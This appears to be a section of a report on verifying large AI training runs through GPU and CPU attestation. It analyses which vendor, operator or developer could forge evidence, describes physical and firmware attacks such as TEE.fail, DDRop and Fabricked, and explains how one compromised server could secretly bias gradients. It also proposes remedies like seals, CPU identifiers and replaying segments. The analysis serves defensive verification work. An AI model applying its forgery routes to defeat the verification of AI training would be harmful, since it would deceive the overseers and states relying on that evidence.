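The developer of the hypothetical run gives up days or weeks of computing time to obtain signed evidence. An outsider can rely on that evidence only if NVIDIA, Intel, the data centre operator and the developer are honest and keep their signing keys safe. Each could produce false evidence in a different way, and some of it would be much harder to notice.

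### Where the signatures come from

Every part of a GPU report depends on NVIDIA, which supplies the identity key, certificates, firmware and reference values, and runs the services that check them. The verifier also depends on NVIDIA to explain mismatches. When memory repairs made some Hopper GPUs fail attestation, NVIDIA stated that the failures were not a security vulnerability, which a verifier could not have worked out from the reports.

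NVIDIA's driver and closed-source CUDA libraries also run inside the CVM, where they handle the training data and weights unencrypted. The CPU's measurements identify which version runs there, but the verifier has to trust what that version does.

A CPU quote depends on Intel in a similar way. According to Rezabek and colleagues, a small Intel program in its own protected area of the processor generates the key that signs quotes. A second Intel program checks the first and signs its key, using another key that the processor derives from its own secrets and its firmware level. Intel's certification service issues a certificate for this second key. The verifier therefore trusts Intel's root key, its certification service, both programs and the TDX module.

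The operator normally holds none of these keys, but a cloud provider may hold a different key that it uses to certify the TPMs in its own machines.

### What each party could forge alone

| Party | What it controls | What it could forge alone | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Root key, device keys, firmware, reference values, checking services | An identity for a GPU that doesn't exist; a "genuine" result for altered firmware | Other customers, if they compare firmware and reference values; a verifier that checks locally would catch a false answer from the remote service |
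| Intel (or AMD) | Root key, certificates, security firmware | A complete CPU quote for software that never ran | Probably nobody, from the quote alone |
| Operator with software access only | Host software, power, storage, network | Nothing, if the firmware has no exploitable flaw; it can withhold evidence | The verifier, who would see gaps in the record |
| Operator with physical access | The hardware as well | CPU quotes, using a key taken from a machine | Probably nobody, from the quote alone |
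| Cloud provider | Certificates for its TPMs | A statement that a machine stands in its data centre | An inspector who visits the site |
| Developer | Training code and image | No hardware signature, but it could put a dishonest program behind a correct hash | Whoever reads the source |

To exploit a false GPU identity, NVIDIA would need the operator's help to install a device that uses it. The device would also be difficult to engineer, because it would have to take part in the driver's encrypted session and return believable training results.

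A false CPU quote is much easier to use. Anyone who can sign one can run any software on ordinary machines and put any hash in the report-data field, including one that ties the quote to genuine reports from listed GPUs. The GPU's report does not cover the training program, so checking the GPUs would not reveal that the quote is false.

Intel and NVIDIA are separate companies, which makes a joint fraud less likely. But the verifier can't check one company's evidence against the other's, because each vouches for a different part of the server. The Vera Rubin rack would remove this separation. NVIDIA makes both its CPUs and its GPUs, so both parts of the evidence would depend on NVIDIA's keys.

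### What outsiders could inspect in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, could study only one GPU at a time because their server's protected mode did not yet support more.

| Part of the system | What the researchers could see | What remained hidden |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | Its source code, which they modified to record messages | How the GPU handles those messages internally |
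| Attestation | The certificate chain, the reports and the checking software | How the GPU produces the report |
| GPU start-up | The signed firmware files and the order in which the driver sends them | The firmware's source, and how one security processor hands over to the next |
| Control registers | Which addresses the host can still read | What those addresses do |
| CUDA | Which session keys it fetches, and its calls to an encryption library | How it protects programs and their settings on the way to the GPU |
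| Links between GPUs | Nothing, with one GPU | All of it |

NVIDIA attributes attestation to the FSP processor in a company talk but to SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues could not determine which account was right, but they consider the difference harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

Gu and colleagues found further gaps beyond the exposed command-queue markers. When the driver wipes GPU memory before reuse, the host cannot alter the signed commands, but it can tamper with the unprotected signal that the wipe is complete. The security processor that sends this signal cannot encrypt, and the researchers could not find out why. In their talk slides, they conclude that the system secures bulk data but not always the context around it. They did not claim they could forge a GPU report.

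This is encouraging, but only for a single H100. The hypothetical run depends on eight-GPU Blackwell servers, encrypted NVLink and CUDA, and the study could not determine how any of these is protected. Blackwell's start-up sequence may differ from the H100's, because the driver's code includes a new route through SEC2. NVIDIA could answer many of these questions by letting an independent laboratory read the firmware under a confidentiality agreement and publish its conclusions.

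### Attacks that need access to the machine

TEE.fail, the attack that paired a stolen CPU signing key with a report from another GPU, requires physical access to a server. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced it in October 2025. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, their forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". A verifier who compared the measurements with the published ones would have rejected that quote, but the forger could just as easily have copied the correct values.

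Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. These include both Intel families that NVIDIA supports for the B200, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, so the developer can't avoid the problem by choosing the newer one. AMD's processors are also affected, and SC Media reports that neither company planned a fix.

In 2026, teams from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed an attack called DDRop. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, an attacker who already controls the host's software and has brief physical access can take full control of a protected virtual machine on Intel TDX and forge its attestation. The equipment costs under $200. The effect on AMD's processors is more limited, but no simple software patch will fix the problem for either company. Intel and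 AMD both replied that the attack falls outside their threat models, meaning the set of attackers their products are designed to resist.

A third attack, Fabricked, needed no physical access. ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026 that it let a malicious host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it worked every time. The researchers confirmed it on Zen 5 processors, and AMD also issued firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4, the generations on NVIDIA's list of supported AMD processors.

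AMD took responsibility for fixing this flaw because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against the host's software. The researchers had told the company in August 2025, eight months before the flaw became public. A certificate issued on vulnerable AMD servers during those months would have looked valid. The verifier should therefore keep the firmware versions with the certificate and reassess the certificate whenever someone publishes a new flaw.

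### Why the vendors exclude physical attacks

The vendors' position has a sensible basis. They designed these products for tenants, who can choose a provider with guarded buildings, and they rely on that provider for physical security. Intel points out that in 2021, well before these attacks, it said its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical capabilities and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel did not plan to register the attacks as vulnerabilities.

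Intel says an optional mode that cryptographically checks memory integrity can add protection. The developer should turn it on if the servers support it, and ask Intel whether it helps against the 2026 attacks and whether the attestation quote shows the setting.

AMD excludes physical attacks from its threat model but does not always refuse to fix them. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it declines to fix an attack that needs access to the motherboard. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it announces firmware updates, most of them dated December 2025, for another physical attack. A verifier should ask for such optional fixes, since they may be the only protection available against physical attacks.

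TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes new AMD chips that detect physical interference and refuse to start. They are adaptive chips for defence, networking and similar uses, not the server CPUs or GPUs that a training run would use. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof".

The verifier of a training claim cannot check whether the vendor's assumption holds, because attestation does not show where a server is located. A tenant can accept the vendor's exclusion, but it becomes a serious gap when the report goes to an outsider who has never seen the site.

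### Why one dishonest server is enough

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In a rented cloud, these roles belong to the provider, the chip vendor and the developer, respectively. In the developer's own data centre, the developer both runs the chips and controls the data, so only the vendor is independent. The vendor has declined responsibility for attacks by people with physical access to the machines.

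The developer can also practise on spare servers, ruin several and start the run only when the forgery works.

Anyone who could forge a quote would need to compromise only one of the 128 servers. If a forged quote admitted modified software at position 57, that server could shift the average by d by adding 128d to its own gradient, as an attacker on an open NVLink connection could. In both cases, the later hashes would all match. In a ring all-reduce, the other servers receive only running sums, so they can't easily tell that one contribution was too large. Genuine evidence from the other 127 servers therefore gives little assurance about this one.

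For the same reason, the developer gains nothing by using Intel processors in half the servers and AMD in the rest. The attacker could attack whichever kind was weaker, so the run would be exposed to the flaws of both.

### Governments and alleged hidden access

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are American companies. A government that could secretly order one of them to sign a certificate or a firmware update could forge attestation evidence as easily as the company itself. Nobody appears to have documented such an order for attestation, but a rival state has to consider the possibility.

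In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US calls for tracking in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a Senate bill introduced that May, would have required exporters of advanced chips to build in a way to verify the chips' location.

NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors. It argued that hidden access or a remote off switch would be a weakness that hackers could find, and would damage trust in American technology. It also has a commercial reason to avoid back doors, because it would lose customers everywhere if one were discovered.

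The Chinese regulator's worry applies even if NVIDIA has done nothing wrong so far, because the firmware is closed, NVIDIA can sign new versions, and American law could change. The regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicion, though. Gu and colleagues reported no deliberate back door, but they could not examine the firmware or explain every register that the host can read, so their study supports neither side.

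Supporters of location checks say they differ from hidden access because the law would require the feature openly and a chip could report its location without letting anyone control it. Opponents reply that the feature would still depend on closed firmware and a vendor that answers to one government. A location check could help a training verifier, but the verifier would be relying on another signature from the same vendor.

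Allies of the United States have similar doubts. Some in Europe promote confidential computing as a way to use foreign cloud companies without depending on them. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies trust in the hardware manufacturer as a core issue that better protocols do not fix.

### Remedies and what they leave open

**An independent operator.** *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running attested checks of private software on a neutral third party's machines. A developer that hosts the machines could forge certificates, and a malicious host could steal the developer's secrets, so the host should have no reason to do either. Large cloud companies are natural candidates, partly because they control access tightly and often keep their data centres' locations secret. The verifier should still check for financial ties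 to the developer, because a developer that rents 128 servers for three months may be an important customer, and some providers and chip vendors invest in AI developers.

The link to the provider's TPM can confirm that the servers are in the cloud, but Rezabek and colleagues could not extend it to AMD's processors, which lack run-time registers. They also found that the link fails where the provider places its own software layer between the virtual machine and the hardware, so the developer should check for such a layer before signing a contract.

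Cameras, seals and inspections have to start when the servers arrive, or preferably at the factory. An attack may need only brief access to a server, and a copied key keeps working after the attacker has removed the equipment. An inspector who first visits in the second month may find a server that looks untouched, even though the developer copied its key before the first training step.

Random visits are also likely to miss a single tampered server. An inspector who opens ten of the 128 servers has about an 8% chance of choosing it. Seals on every server do better, but technicians will have to open some of the servers for repairs. The run is expected to have 26 to 82 interruptions, many of them due to hardware, so the verifier would need a witness on call. Any server opened without a witness should be removed from the roster.

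The manifest already lists the GPUs. It should also list each server's CPU identifier, to tie keys to known machines. Rezabek and colleagues note that this identifier is unique to the processor and available to the CVM. With these identifiers listed, an attacker has to steal a key from every server it wants to imitate, although imitating one may be enough.

The list also helps against relayed evidence. According to SC Media, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, because the protocol checks the software but not the server's location. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing. An expert should therefore formally analyse the run's admission protocol before the verifier signs the manifest.

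Evidence from a second source helps only if it covers the same fact as the first, as the provider's TPM does for location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse machines across different kinds of TEE, so that a stolen vendor key would not be enough to pass attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies a physical GPU by small differences in its memory timing and uses network evidence to reject false claims about its location. This avoids relying on NVIDIA's keys, but the work concerns consumer Blackwell cards, so it would need testing on a B200.

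A verifier that checks the evidence on its own computers is still vulnerable to a stolen key or a dishonest certificate. It should also compare its reference values with those other customers receive, since a value given to only one customer would be a warning sign.

Replaying segments of the run on trusted machines is the only remedy that works even if every signature is false. At the unprotected speed estimated earlier, one eight-GPU server doing the work of all 128 GPUs would need about 44 hours to replay a segment of 125 steps. Eight such servers would need four and a half days to replay twenty segments.

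Replaying a random sample of segments catches a developer who cheats throughout the run, since any replayed segment would fail, but it is much less likely to catch a short intervention. If the developer altered only ten of the 1,875 segments, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 10% of the time. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to replay about 485 segments, or about a quarter of the run. The verifier should therefore also replay segments that look unusual, such as those around a restart.

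### What to accept in each setting

In a rented cloud, the verifier can reasonably accept the signatures if the provider has no stake in the developer. The verifier should ask for the TPM link, current firmware, CPU identifiers in the manifest and a few replayed segments. It still has to trust NVIDIA, Intel and the provider. Cheating would require one of them to help the developer or to let somebody else into the machines.

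When the developer owns the data centre, the signatures alone should not convince anyone who suspects the developer. They still help against intruders and dishonest employees, and they commit the developer to a detailed account that replaying parts of the run can show to be false. For a stronger claim, an outside organisation would need custody of the servers from delivery to the end of the run, and the verifier should replay many more segments of it. If the developer cannot accept these conditions, the certificate should state that the developer had unsupervised physical access.

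Between rival states, the main worry depends on who is checking whom. If China were checking an American developer, it would have reason to distrust the vendors' keys, because the vendors would be under American jurisdiction. If the United States were checking a Chinese developer that used the same chips, the vendors would have little reason to help the developer, and the main worry would be the developer's physical control of the machines. Putting the machines in a third country, with inspectors from both sides, would address the worry about physical control but not distrust of the vendor.

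A verifying state that doesn't trust the chip vendor would want to replay segments of the training run on chips from a supplier it does trust. The developer would then have to train with slower arithmetic that gives the same bits on both suppliers' chips, as the Open-1B run did.
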